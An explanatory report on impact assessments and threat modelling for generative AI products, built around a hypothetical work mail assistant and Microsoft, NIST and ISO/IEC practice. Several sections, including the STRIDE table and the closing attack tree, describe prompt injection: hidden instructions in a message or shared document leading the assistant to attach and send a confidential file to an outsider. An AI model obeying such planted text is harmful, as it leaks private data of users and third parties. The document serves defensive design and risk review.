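# Impact assessments and threat modelling for generative AI products

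## What is reviewed before a generative AI product is released

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or computer code on request. A generative AI product includes the model, its instructions, the data it can draw on, the tools it can operate, its memory, its interface and the people who use it. Before release, companies try to work out what could go wrong with the product, largely through two kinds of review. In an impact assessment, reviewers record who the product could affect, how, and what the company will do about it. In a threat model, they record what in the system needs protecting, who or what could harm it, by which route, and how it will be defended. Reviewers do much of the thinking for both before they have any test results.

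### The layers of a product

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) divides AI technology into three layers. The bottom layer is the model, the trained system that turns an input into an output. Training a large general-purpose model takes a great deal of computing power, so relatively few companies do it. The middle layer is the platform, a set of hosted services that developers use to run a model, connect it to tools and memory, set its permissions, and filter its inputs and outputs. Cloud companies typically operate these services. The top layer is the application, which people use directly. Its maker may be the company that trained the model or a small firm that pays for the model by use.

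One company can own the whole stack. Microsoft, for example, trains an image model called MAI-Image-2, offers it to developers on its Foundry platform and builds it into Bing Image Creator. Other applications combine models from several suppliers. Agents, meaning AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by using tools and taking actions, have no fixed place in the stack, because a model, a platform or an application can each provide part of an agent.

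A good test result at one layer of a product does not show that the next layer is safe. The team behind MAI-Image-2's predecessor first tested the model without filters and could get it to produce a limited set of harmful images, especially with prompts written to get past its training. The team then turned on text and image filters, tested again, and added more detectors. The same model can therefore pose different risks in two products, depending on what surrounds it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also notes in its *AI RMF Core* (2023) that those in charge of one part of an AI system often lack full visibility into or control over the rest, which makes the system's effects hard to anticipate.

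A hypothetical assistant inside a work mail program summarises incoming mail, searches the user's files, and drafts and sends replies. It has 10 million users who each make 20 requests a day, or 200 million in all. Its maker rents the model from one company, runs it on another company's platform and writes only the application. The maker therefore decides what instructions the model gets, which files it can search and whether it can send mail, but has no say in how the model was trained. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, a similar agent made generally available in June 2026, sends mail with attachments and manages calendars on a user's behalf.

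### Words for what can go wrong

Harm is damage to a person, a group or an organisation. In the generative AI volume of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), NIST points out that harm presumes a baseline, a state of affairs that the product makes worse. If the mail assistant summarises a long message and omits the sentence with the deadline, a user who misses the deadline has been harmed, provided they would have noticed the sentence without the assistant. People other than the user can also be harmed. If the assistant attaches a salary letter to the wrong reply, the colleague whose salary it discloses is harmed most.

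A threat is a person or event that could cause harm. NIST's glossary definition of *cyber threat* includes accidents, since it covers any circumstance or event that could harm people or organisations through, for instance, unauthorised access to an information system or disclosure of its contents. Threat modellers usually have an adversary in mind. For the mail assistant, that could be an outsider who sends the user a message containing hidden instructions for the assistant. This attack, called prompt injection, places text where a model will read it so that the model follows it as an instruction.

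A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat can exploit or trigger, and NIST's *vulnerability* entry covers weak procedures as well as weak code. In the mail assistant, it might simply be permission to send mail to any outside address without asking the user first. The outsider with the hidden instructions needs that permission, or something like it, to get a file out.

A failure mode is a distinct way a product can go wrong, with or without an attacker. For example, the mail assistant might choose the wrong contact when two have the same name.

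In misuse, the product does what a user with harmful intent wants, as when an employee has the assistant write two hundred fake invoices in the style of the finance department. In a malfunction, the product fails an honest user, for example by giving Tuesday as the meeting day in its summary of a message that says Thursday. NIST suggests both as possible headings for sorting the risks of generative AI, along with a third for risks to society at large. *International AI safety report 2026*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, summarises an international scientific review that uses the same three headings, with effects on the labour market as its example of the third.

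The headings overlap. NIST lists data privacy under all three, since a salary letter can be disclosed through a mix-up of names or because a nosy employee asked for it. Hidden instructions in a message are also hard to classify, because the user is honest but someone else has made the product go wrong. NIST's November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), separates attacks on AI systems from harms that arise from misuse, malfunction or "unintended actions". ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the bulletin's term for AI.) This separation is more useful for planning a review than the three headings, since a threat model deals best with attacks and an impact assessment has to cover the other harms as well.

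Risk, finally, combines two quantities. NIST defines it as a composite of how probable an event is and how bad its consequences would be.

### Where the two reviews come from

Impact assessments were first used for environmental effects. Since 1970, the US National Environmental Policy Act has required federal agencies to write a statement of likely effects before they go ahead with major projects. Privacy regulators later adopted the practice, and since 2018 the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has required organisations to assess the impact of any processing of personal data that is likely to put people's rights at high risk before the processing starts. Human rights specialists also do impact assessments. Microsoft commissioned one on AI in 2018 and another on generative AI in 2024.

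Threat modelling developed in software security in the 1990s. In a 1994 textbook, Edward Amoroso drew "threat trees" to show how an attacker could exploit a weakness in a computer system. Bruce Schneier's attack trees followed in 1998, with the attacker's goal at the root and the ways of reaching it as leaves. A year later, Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg at Microsoft wrote STRIDE, a checklist of six types of threat that is still in use.

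Impact assessment and threat modelling still reflect their origins in environmental review and security engineering. The author of an environmental statement has to consider people downstream who will never use the dam. An impact assessor reviewing the mail assistant likewise considers people who email its users but never agreed to have software read their messages. A security engineer starts from a diagram of the system and an imagined opponent, which helps to find how a file could be leaked but is unlikely to reveal that the summaries are worse in Portuguese.

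### Four functions, and where the reviews fit

Many companies organise this work around NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which is voluntary and applies to AI of every kind. The framework groups the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST expects most organisations to set up governance, start with mapping, and then move back and forth between the functions. NIST is now revising the framework, partly because the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

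Governance means deciding who is responsible, which rules apply and how much risk the organisation will tolerate. At the company that makes the mail assistant, this means naming the executive who is accountable for the decision to release it.

Mapping means establishing the context and finding the risks in it. The team records the assistant's purpose, its expected users and setting, and which parts come from other companies. It also lists the foreseeable effects on individuals, groups and society, and estimates the likelihood and size of each. According to NIST, the team should then know enough to make an initial go/no-go decision. The mail assistant's maker might decide at this point to ship summaries and drafts but leave out sending.

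Measuring the risks on the map means testing the product for them. An evaluation is a repeatable test of how often a product behaves in a given way. For the risk that an email assistant replies to the wrong person, an evaluation could consist of 10,000 invented requests in mailboxes that each contain two people with the same name. If 30 replies go to the wrong person, the failure rate on that test is 0.3%. In red teaming, which is less scripted, people or programs look for weaknesses by trying to make the product fail. For example, they might send message after message until one gets the assistant to forward a file.

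Managing risks means acting on the results, which Microsoft describes as putting in place mitigations that bring risks down to an acceptable level. For example, the maker could have the assistant show each reply to the user before sending it. Some users will approve replies without looking, so some risk remains. Specialists call the risk left after the planned defences residual risk. Someone with the authority must then accept it or hold the release.

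Impact assessments and threat models belong mainly to mapping, and evaluations and red teaming mainly to measuring. Microsoft, for example, places its threat modelling practices under "map" and its AI Red Team under "measure". Measurement depends heavily on the map. NIST tells organisations to choose metrics for the risks they listed while mapping, starting with the most significant, and to document any risks they will not or cannot measure. Eight of the thirteen items in its list of what to evaluate include the phrase "as identified in the map function". A team that follows this advice exactly will build no test for a risk that nobody wrote down. If the map of the mail assistant has no entry for two contacts with the same name, the team will not create the 10,000 requests that test for this risk, and good scores on the other tests will not show whether the assistant handles it correctly.

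The same activity can be mapping or measuring, depending on its purpose. NIST's suggestions for mapping include red teaming "to identify anomalous or unforeseen failure modes", and its suggestions for measuring include impact assessments carried out with people who represent the product's users. A red team is mapping when it looks for a kind of failure nobody has thought of, and measuring when it runs a known attack 500 times to see how often it works.

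### One company's release process

Microsoft follows the four functions and adds a central check before release. The process begins with a few factual questions that any employee can answer about the product or feature they want to launch. Rules then assign a risk level and automatically determine which requirements apply. The product team does the mapping, testing and mitigation, with guidance from specialists elsewhere in the company, and separate assessment teams check that the work is adequate.

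Engineers can answer factual questions, such as whether a feature sends messages, more reliably than they can judge whether the feature is dangerous. But a feature will look routine if its danger lies in something the questions don't cover. Microsoft has added quality control to check that cases get suitable requirements. In 2025 it also started a programme to examine new capabilities, such as memory that lasts between conversations, before formal policy covers them.

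The company sends some cases to a second, stricter review, called Sensitive Uses, because foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect someone's life chances, safety or rights. Copilot Cowork went through this review because it can take actions. The reviewers worked with the AI Red Team and identified three areas of risk: attacks (including prompt injection), harmful content, and accuracy and robustness. The product team built evaluations for these risks and added defences. Cowork must get the user's explicit approval before it sends or changes content, unless the user already gave permission in the original instructions. Cowork had a limited release in late March 2026, about three months before its general release.

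This is a useful model for the mail assistant's maker, but the exception for permission given in advance could be wide, since a user who types "answer all of these for me" may have approved everything that follows. The case study also gives little detail about results. Microsoft writes that the tests showed "a higher degree of resistance" to the risks, but gives no failure rates and does not say what the resistance was higher than.

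From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release, 30% of which involved agents. In the same period, it handled more than 450 Sensitive Uses cases, close to a quarter of all those it has received since 2019. More than 30% of the cases from this period involved agents or similar forms of autonomy.

These figures show that a review process exists, that people use it and that agents now make up a large part of its work. They do not show how many releases the reviewers changed, delayed or stopped, or how deep a typical review went. The depth may vary a good deal, since the AI Red Team carried out just over 100 operations in 2025, or roughly one for every 25 reviews. However, the two counts cover periods that only partly overlap, and product teams also run their own tests.

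The figures also don't measure how much harm the reviews prevented, because the count of completed reviews would be the same whether reviewers caught every serious flaw or missed them all. In one case Microsoft describes, external researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to access files without leaving a record in the audit log, which customers rely on to see who opened what. Microsoft searched more than 90 million security records, found no evidence that anyone had been harmed, and fixed the logging.

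## How an impact assessment is carried out

An impact assessment starts from a description of a product and ends with a signed record of whom the product could harm and what its maker will do about it. The team writing it needs to know the product's purpose, its features, the data it uses, and where and in which languages people will use it. They list the product's uses, the people each use affects, and the benefits and harms to each of those people. They then consider what happens when the product fails or someone misuses it, and choose mitigations. Someone with authority either accepts the residual risk and signs the assessment, or asks the team to do more.

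Much of the public detail about these steps comes from Microsoft. In June 2022 the company released the blank form that its product teams filled in, the *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (Microsoft (2022)), along with a guide. Both are still available on Microsoft's *Tools and practices* page. The company has since rewritten its Responsible AI Standard, the internal rules behind the form. ISO/IEC also published an international standard in 2025, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment*, usually known by its number, 42005.

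### From uses to sign-off

Microsoft (2022), in its guide to the form, tells teams to list every use they can think of, "no matter how outlandish they seem at first", and then to sort the list. An intended use is one the team designs and tests for, and its description names the user, the task and the place. For example, file search is a feature of the mail assistant, while an office worker using it to find last year's contract before a call is an intended use. An unsupported use is one the team can reasonably foresee but has not designed or tested for, or one it advises customers to avoid. Misuse covers hacking, deliberate harm and honest mistakes.

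The guide's running example is hospital software that predicts how long each patient will stay, so that staff can allocate beds. An insurer could use the same predictions to refuse payment for extra days. The software wasn't designed for this use, which could badly hurt patients. Teams therefore check every use on the list, including unsupported uses and misuses, for signs that it is especially sensitive.

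For each intended use, the team next lists the stakeholders, the people who stand to gain or lose from it. Microsoft gives ten prompts for finding them. Six cover people who deal directly with the product: users, people the product evaluates, those who oversee it, those who own or deploy it, those who build it, and attackers. The other four cover people who may never touch it: bystanders, relatives and other associates, wider communities, and regulators and campaign groups.

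The imaginary hospital team records patients as people the software makes predictions about. One member had called them users, but staff operate the software. The team then separates scheduled patients from emergency patients, because the software may predict less accurately for someone who arrives with an unusual injury and no medical history. If the team assessed all patients as one group, good average accuracy could hide poor predictions for emergency patients.

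The team lists the benefits and harms for each stakeholder, using prompts on topics such as human oversight and whether the product works worse for some groups. It also describes predictable failures, including false alarms and missed cases, and ways people could misuse the product. The guide suggests imagining a very negative news story about the product.

The team then checks all the uses against three criteria. In its 2026 wording, Microsoft requires the stricter Sensitive Uses review if foreseeable use or misuse could lead to any of these:

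- a consequential impact on someone's legal status or life opportunities, as with a system that prioritises access to healthcare;
- significant physical or psychological injury, as with a safety alert system in a factory;
- a restriction or violation of human rights, as with cameras in public spaces that could limit the right to assemble.

Finally, the team gathers all the harms into a summary table. In the hospital example, patients on low incomes may have had short stays because they could not afford longer ones. The software could learn to predict short stays for these patients, which would reduce their access to beds. The team plans to compare the software's predictions for them with those for other patients, and to change the design if it finds a disparity.

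Microsoft's summary table has columns for the harm, the company rule that applies and ideas for mitigation, but none for likelihood, severity or residual risk. Teams must discuss any harms that "remain unmitigated", which helps when a harm has no mitigation, but more often a mitigation works in part. If the hospital team reduced a two-day error to half a day, the form would have no obvious place to record the remaining half day or who agreed to accept it.

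Under the previous version of its Standard, Microsoft told teams to do the assessment early, typically while defining the product, and to get approval before development started. At that stage a team can still change the design easily, but it has little evidence about how the product behaves. Teams therefore had to update the assessment at least once a year, whenever they added an intended use, and before each new release stage. Microsoft's *RAI Assessment Template*, a newer engineering document, warns that the assessment cannot certify that a system is completely safe or fair.

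### ISO/IEC 42005 and Microsoft's 2026 Standard

ISO/IEC 42005 covers most of the same topics, with more on data, algorithms and models. ISO (2025) recommends it to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. It is guidance, and companies do not need certification to follow it, as the law firm CMS points out in *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*.

The ISO/IEC standard differs most from Microsoft's approach in how it treats misuse. Its final draft defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that the maker did not intend but that can result from the readily predictable behaviour of intended users. This covers a user who approves the mail assistant's replies without reading them, but not an outsider who mails hidden instructions to the assistant, because the outsider is not an intended user. Microsoft counts attackers both as stakeholders and under misuse. A company that relied on the ISO/IEC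 definition would have to make sure its threat model covered the outsider. The standard does have an annex on coordinating the assessment with others, such as those for security, human rights and data protection.

ISO/IEC 42005 and Microsoft's 2022 form also differ on how to judge harms. According to CMS, assessors who follow ISO/IEC 42005 should evaluate the magnitude and likelihood of each impact, but Microsoft's form has no columns for these. ISO/IEC let each organisation set its own thresholds for sensitive uses, while Microsoft applies the same three criteria to every team. A company that sets its own threshold can fit it to its business, but can also set it high enough to exclude its own product.

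ISO/IEC 42005 gives a longer list of reasons to reassess, including changes in the users, the data, the law and the system's performance. It advises doing the new assessment before making the change. If the mail assistant's supplier replaced the model with a new version, that would be a reason to reassess under ISO/IEC 42005. Under Microsoft's 2022 rules, the reassessment might wait for the annual update, since the intended uses and the release stage would be the same.

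Microsoft's 2026 Standard partly closes that gap. One chapter covers AI that the company develops, and a new one covers AI that it deploys from other firms. Core requirements apply to every model, platform or application, and scenario requirements are added in specific cases, such as agents, the most advanced models, and products that hold open-ended conversations and remember their users. The first core requirement is to "know" the technology, which means finding out whether it has capabilities or uses that call for further assessment.

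The 2022 form was organised around intended uses, so a new capability could be missed if the intended use stayed the same. Under the 2026 rules, the mail assistant would have to meet the core requirements for applications and the scenario requirements for agents. If its maker later let it remember personal details between conversations, more requirements could apply, even if the assistant was still only for work mail.

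### The mail assistant's assessment

The mail assistant has three main intended uses: an office worker summarises incoming mail, finds information in files, or answers mail. They need separate treatment because people play a different part in each. A wrong summary does no harm until someone relies on it, whereas a reply sent to the wrong person does harm at once. A first version of the stakeholder table might look like this:

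| Stakeholder | Possible benefit | Possible harm | First idea for a mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Spends less time on mail | Misses a deadline that the summary left out | Link each line of the summary to the original sentence |
| User who works in Portuguese | The same | Gets worse summaries than colleagues who work in English | Test each language and delay the weak ones |
| Sender of incoming mail | Gets a faster answer | Software processes a message meant for one person's eyes | Keep messages out of training data and delete temporary copies |
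| Person mentioned in mail or files | Probably none | The assistant sends their salary letter to the wrong person | Show the full address and attachments before sending |
| Recipient of a reply | Gets a faster answer | Relies on a promise the user never meant to make | Label replies that the assistant drafted |
| Job applicant whose CV arrives by mail | Gets a faster decision | A recruiter rejects them because of a poor summary | Refuse requests to rank applicants |
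| User's employer | Staff get more done | A reply commits the firm to the wrong price | Let administrators switch off sending |

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork has some of these mitigations. It labels its output as AI-assisted, and it refuses requests to evaluate an individual employee's performance or to profile people by protected characteristics such as religion.

The table also helps the team apply the sensitive-use criteria. Ranking job applicants is an unsupported but foreseeable use, and it affects life opportunities. If the assistant leaves a safety warning out of a summary, a factory supervisor could miss it, which could lead to injury. An employer with access to staff mailboxes could use the search function to find out who is organising a union, which threatens the right to associate. The assistant could therefore meet all three criteria, although a team that looked only at the three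 intended uses might well have concluded that it met none.

The salary letter example shows how to trace one harm from start to finish. The stakeholder is the colleague whose salary is in the letter. The user asks the assistant to send the letter to Maria in payroll, but the assistant picks a different Maria.

Suppose that 5% of the assistant's 200 million daily requests end in a sent reply, or 10 million replies a day. If one in a hundred of these is for someone who shares a name with another contact, the assistant has to choose between two people 100,000 times a day. At the 0.3% failure rate from the invented test earlier, it chooses the wrong person 300 times. If one in fifty of those misdirected replies contains private information about a third person, the assistant discloses such information to the wrong person six times a day.

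The mitigation is a screen that shows the full address and the attachments before anything is sent. If users notice two thirds of the mistakes, the residual risk is two disclosures a day, or about 730 a year. The product's owner can accept that risk, add another defence, such as making the user pick from a list whenever two contacts share a name, or release the assistant without the ability to send messages.

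Most of these numbers are guesses, and the result is very sensitive to some of them. If users catch only one mistake in ten, the residual risk rises to nearly 2,000 disclosures a year. Writing the guesses down is still useful because the team can then test the one that matters most, in this case how carefully people read the approval screen. The calculation also shows that the risk falls on the colleague whose salary leaks, who has no say in whether the user approves the reply or an executive approves the release.

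### Microsoft's image models

Microsoft has described how it assessed two image models, MAI-Image-1 (launched in autumn 2025) and MAI-Image-2 (launched in spring 2026). The development teams identified explicit violence, nudity and child safety as the key risks. They filtered violent images and images of child sexual abuse out of the training data so that the models would be less likely to learn to produce them.

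Testing of MAI-Image-1 had five steps. In the first three, described earlier, the team tested the model without filters and then with them, and finally added detectors for a small number of mostly mild or ambiguous images. In the fourth, the team used a public benchmark, on which the improved filters blocked more images. Microsoft describes the remaining cases as highly ambiguous.

The team found only in the fifth step, a review devoted to child safety, that the model could draw children when a prompt merely implied them. Microsoft's example is "people jumping on a trampoline". It doesn't mention children, so a filter that checks only the prompt has little basis for blocking it. The team adjusted the sensitivity threshold so that the system blocked more images, and accepted that it would block some harmless ones too.

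Child safety had been on the list of risks from the beginning, but only as a broad heading, and nobody found this particular route to harm until after four rounds of testing. The heading was still useful because it gave the team a reason to hold a separate review. A broad entry in an impact assessment can lead to a specific finding if someone is assigned to investigate it.

For MAI-Image-2, the team used the same basic safeguards and checked more than 2,000 images by hand. Very few looked potentially harmful. Microsoft calls those ambiguous too, such as an image of a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy. The safety system blocked all sexualised or exploitative content involving children, and the team assessed the model's risk as low.

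By a standard statistical rule, a test of 2,000 images with no failures still leaves room for a true failure rate of up to about 0.15%, or 1,500 images in every million. That limit holds only if the test prompts resembled what the public would type. Microsoft gives no failure rates for either model, so outsiders cannot estimate the residual risk.

Microsoft also lists the key risks by type of image. A list of stakeholders might have added the person shown in a fake photograph, or the person a fraudster deceives with it. Elsewhere in the same report, Microsoft describes deepfakes and impersonation as growing forms of misuse, but it does not include them among the key risks for these two models.

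### A product with no list of uses

It is harder to know where to start looking for uses of a general-purpose chatbot than of a tool for work email or image generation, because the same person might ask the chatbot for a recipe, a tenancy agreement and advice about chest pain in a single evening.

Microsoft's 2022 guide offers only a little help with products that work in many settings. It advises teams to concentrate on the uses they are designing and testing for, and they can describe the setting as broadly as "at work" or "online". For a platform technology, they can list one or a few example uses.

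The objection is that "intended use" then means very little. The rest of the assessment depends on it. If the intended use is to let anyone ask anything, the stakeholders are everyone and the harms could be almost anything. A company could also choose harmless examples as its intended uses, call dangerous uses unsupported, and leave users to deal with the consequences.

A completed form from New Zealand shows how this can happen even with a narrower product. In *Responsible AI Impact Assessment for Project GovGPT* (2024), Whitman, Atkinson and Garland used Microsoft's template to assess a pilot chatbot that answered questions about government services. They listed one intended use, which covered anyone looking for answers from government websites. They answered "No" to all three sensitive-use criteria. But the criterion on life opportunities explicitly covers access to social welfare benefits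 and services, and one of the ready-made questions on the chatbot's opening page was "what benefits am I entitled to as a business owner?"

Whitman and colleagues foresaw that the chatbot could give incorrect information and that people could trick it into producing harmful answers. Their summary table includes neither problem, and its only entry is on biased information. The released copy may be a draft, since the sign-off row is blank and the list of languages is only a placeholder. Officials also withheld the stakeholder table, which may have been more thorough. The form is therefore weak evidence about how careful the project was. It does show that a team can fill in most of the boxes for a very broad use without having to think about any particular person who might get a wrong answer.

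Assessors can respond to this objection by working through scenarios or types of user instead. Microsoft did this with health. People ask more than 50 million health questions a day across its consumer products, and nearly one in five health conversations with Copilot, its general chatbot, involves someone assessing their own symptoms. Microsoft built a separate space for these questions, Copilot Health, and gave it its own Sensitive Uses review.

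The reviewers and the product team found two main risks. Answers might not be based on credible sources, or they might miss something important about the user. For example, someone who asks about calf pain may not think to mention a recent long-haul flight, which would make a blood clot more likely. The team therefore designed Copilot Health to ask follow-up questions. More than 250 clinicians from over two dozen countries, along with members of the public, helped evaluate it. Microsoft released it to a limited group of adults in the United States in May 2026.

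Finding the problem in the calf pain scenario did not require a full list of Copilot's uses. But users can still type the same question into the ordinary chat window, so the scenario needs to be assessed there too.

In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) tried two ways of structuring the brainstorming. They used a chatbot companion as their example of a general-purpose use. One method was empathy mapping, in which a team picks a stakeholder and writes down what that person sees, says, does, hears, thinks and feels. The researchers asked each team to choose two people, one they could relate to and one they could not. This should make teams less likely to consider only people like themselves.

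The other method, the futures wheel, follows chains of consequences. The team imagines that the product has become mainstream, asks what would happen next, and repeats the question twice more. For a companion chatbot, the team might write that lonely people talk to it every evening, then that they see their friends less, and then that local clubs lose members. The team would struggle to identify the clubs from a list of users, because the clubs never use the chatbot.

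A general-purpose model is even less tied to a particular use, so assessors can start from types of risk. Microsoft's team did this with MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model meant for a wide range of tasks. The team identified harmful content, agents and misuse for cyberattacks as the key sources of risk, and gave selected customers access to the model before its public preview in August 2026.

The reply is good, but it changes what a reviewer can learn from a finished assessment. A set of scenarios is a sample of what people will do with the product, and its value depends on how the team chose it. Records of real use are a good guide to what is common, as the health figures show, but a new product has none, and rare uses can be the most dangerous. The team should therefore record how it chose its scenarios and which ones it rejected, so that a reviewer can object before release.

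## How a threat model is built

A threat model starts from the product's parts and the data that moves between them, so a team can build one without a complete list of uses. Much of the work follows four questions: what is the team working on, what can go wrong, how will the team respond, and did it do a good job? Adam Shostack, a consultant who used to work on threat modelling at Microsoft, refined them between 2006 and 2014. People often change the first question to "What are we building?" Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, advises against this because it leads teams to analyse the entire product, including finished parts that are expensive to change. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, by fifteen practitioners including Shostack, changes the last question to "Did we do a good enough job?" Shostack sees the benefit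 of this wording for organisations that are just starting, but points out that "good enough" is hard to assess.

AWS's *Threat modeling your generative AI workload to evaluate security risk*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, describes what a team should produce for each question. For the first, the team draws diagrams and records its assumptions and design decisions. For the second, it lists threats, each written as a sentence that gives the source of the threat, what it needs beforehand, what it does and what is harmed. For the mail assistant, one entry might read: "An outsider who knows a user's address can send hidden instructions that make the assistant attach a contract to its reply, which discloses the contract to a competitor." For the third question, the team chooses defences, ideally at least one to prevent each threat and one to detect it. For the fourth, it turns the threats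 into tests and decides which events will trigger a new review, such as a feature that changes where data goes.

### Assets, adversaries and the diagram

Assets are the things worth protecting. The mail assistant's assets include the contents of mail and files, the ability to send mail in the user's name, and the log of what the assistant did.

Adversaries differ in what they want and what they can do. An outsider can send the user a message but can't log in, while a colleague can log in but can't open the finance director's files. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) points out that a company worried about bored graduate students can usually ignore bribery and blackmail, whereas one worried about organised crime has to consider expensive attacks by people willing to go to jail. Ruling out too much this way is risky. *Threat Modeling* (Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, 2006), a guide to Microsoft's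 method, warns teams against relaxing just because they can't imagine why anyone would want their data.

Threat modellers usually draw the system as a data flow diagram. Circles stand for processes, which are running programs. Pairs of parallel lines stand for data stores, arrows for data flows, and rectangles for people and systems outside the team's control. Dotted lines mark trust boundaries, where data passes from a less trusted part to a more trusted one. Hernan and colleagues call these boundaries perhaps the most subjective part of the diagram, since trust depends on the task. For example, you might trust a mechanic with your car but not with your teeth.

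The mail assistant's diagram has rectangles for the user and for the people who exchange mail with the user. It has five processes:

- a mail server, which receives incoming messages and stores them;
- a search tool, which fetches messages and files;
- a prompt builder, which combines the maker's instructions, the user's request and the search results into one text, the prompt;
- the model, which turns the prompt into a summary, a draft or a request to use a tool;
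- a sending tool, which shows the user each draft and its attachments, and sends it after approval.

There are three data stores, for mail, files and the activity log.

One of Hernan and colleagues' rules for checking a diagram like this is that every store needs someone who writes to it and someone who reads it. The log has no reader, so the team adds the employer's administrator as another rectangle. The file store has no writer, so the team asks who puts files there and finds that they include outside partners who share documents with the user. Hidden instructions in those documents could therefore reach the assistant without anyone sending a message.

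The team then marks four trust boundaries. The first is the edge of the employer's system, where mail and shared documents arrive from strangers. The second is the entrance to the prompt builder, where text from those messages and documents joins the maker's instructions. The third is the link to the model, because the model runs on another company's platform. The fourth is between the model and each tool, where generated text turns into a search or a sent message. A teaching exercise in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise draws a separate boundary for every tool an agent calls. This makes sense for the mail assistant, since a bad search is much easier to undo than a bad reply.

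People can reasonably disagree about what a threat model's diagram should show. The security firm Trail of Bits published a threat model of Comet, an AI web browser, and Shostack + Associates' *Appsec roundup* (2026) commented that showing outside web servers as external parties would have been useful. The Threat Modeling Manifesto recommends making several diagrams, because each may show different problems.

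### STRIDE

STRIDE, the checklist of threats from 1999, helps with the second question. Each of its six categories is the opposite of a property a secure system should have.

Spoofing means pretending to be someone or something else, as when a criminal sets up a website that looks like a bank's. It undermines authentication, which means knowing who you are dealing with. Tampering means changing data or code without permission, which damages integrity. Repudiation means doing something and then plausibly denying it. For example, a salesperson might overwrite last week's figures and claim never to have touched them. The usual defence is a reliable log.

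Information disclosure means someone sees data they should not, which breaks confidentiality. Denial of service means making a system unavailable, for example by flooding it with requests. Elevation of privilege means gaining permissions one should not have, which violates authorisation. For example, an ordinary employee might find a way to act as an administrator.

At first, Microsoft's engineers brainstormed threats from a diagram, but Microsoft's *STRIDE chart* (2007) reports that the exercise worked much better with some structure. The structure came from noticing that some threats make no sense for some elements. An attacker can impersonate a person, and a person can deny having done something. But a stored file has no privileges to elevate, because it only holds data. This gives the standard table:

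| Element | Spoofing | Tampering | Repudiation | Information disclosure | Denial of service | Elevation of privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside party | Yes | | Yes | | | |
| Process | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data store | | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | |
| Data flow | | Yes | | Yes | Yes | |

Versions of STRIDE differ on whether repudiation applies to data stores. Hernan and colleagues leave it out. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, What does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling?* includes it because many stores hold logs, and an attacker may flood a log with entries to hide what happened.

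### STRIDE applied to the mail assistant

Before using the table, the team has to decide what kind of element the model is. In *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System* (2025), Nagaraja and Bahsi planned to run a model on their own servers, so they drew it as a process and considered all six categories. If they had used a model through another company's service, they would have drawn it as an outside party, with spoofing and repudiation as the main threats.

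The mail assistant's maker uses another company's service. If it followed that convention, its entry for the model would leave out tampering, the category that covers prompt injection. The arrows to and from the model would still get a tampering entry, but a team looking at an arrow is likely to think of someone intercepting the traffic. The maker should draw the model as a process because, although it can't control how the model works inside, it decides what text goes in and what the output is allowed to do.

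Here is a first pass over three of the elements:

| Threat | Model | Mail store | Sending tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A fake service answers in place of the real model | | Another program poses as the assistant and asks the tool to send a message |
| Tampering | Hidden instructions in a message change what the model does | Someone alters an old message, so the summary is wrong | An attacker changes the recipient after the user has approved the reply |
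| Repudiation | No record shows which message led the model to request an action | An employee deletes a sent message and denies having written it | The user blames the assistant for a reply, and the log can't settle it |
| Information disclosure | An answer includes details from another customer's mail | An employee finds a way to read a manager's mail | The tool attaches a confidential file to an outside reply |
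| Denial of service | Thousands of very long messages use up the model's capacity | Junk fills the mailbox and new mail bounces | The tool sends so much spam that other companies block the employer's mail |
| Elevation of privilege | A stranger's text triggers an action that only the user should control | | The tool uses its own broad access to attach a file the user isn't allowed to open |

Every entry in the mail store column could appear in the threat model of a mail program with no AI. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review that draws on 198 papers about attacks and defences, stresses that products built on language models inherit the threats of ordinary software. One of its examples is a flaw in an open-source component of ChatGPT that exposed users' names, email addresses and payment details. A team that spends all its time on hidden instructions could easily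 overlook such a flaw.

The categories also overlap. An outsider's hidden instructions could fit under tampering, elevation of privilege or information disclosure, depending on where the team looks. Hernan and colleagues advise against worrying too much about the label, and even welcome some repetition, since a team that overlooks a threat under one heading may find it under another. But repetition can hide a real difference. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of the software that runs agents, divides tampering in two, because an attacker's text crosses one boundary at the prompt builder and another where the software acts on the model's output. Filtering messages before they enter the prompt protects the first boundary, while protecting the second requires checking the actions in that output, such as sending a file to a stranger.

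### An attack tree for a leaked file

STRIDE produces a long list of separate threats, but an attacker may need several of them in sequence. An attack tree, with the attacker's goal at its root, shows how they combine. The attacker needs only one branch at an OR node but every branch at an AND node. In Schneier's example, a thief can open a safe by picking the lock, cutting it open or learning the combination. To learn the combination by eavesdropping, the thief has to listen to a conversation and also get the owner to say the combination aloud.

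A small tree for the mail assistant might look like this:

- **Goal: an outsider gets a confidential file (any one of these)**
  - Trick the user into revealing their password, then log in
  - Bribe an employee who can open the file
  - Get the assistant to send the file (all of these)
    - Put hidden instructions in a message or a shared document
    - The search tool finds the file
    - The model follows the instructions
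    - The sending tool accepts the outsider's address
    - The user approves the reply without noticing the attachment, or gave permission in advance

The team can close that branch by making any one of the last five steps impossible. If it can only make a step harder, it can estimate what each route would cost an attacker. The cost of an AND node is the sum of its branches' costs, and the cost of an OR node is that of its cheapest branch.

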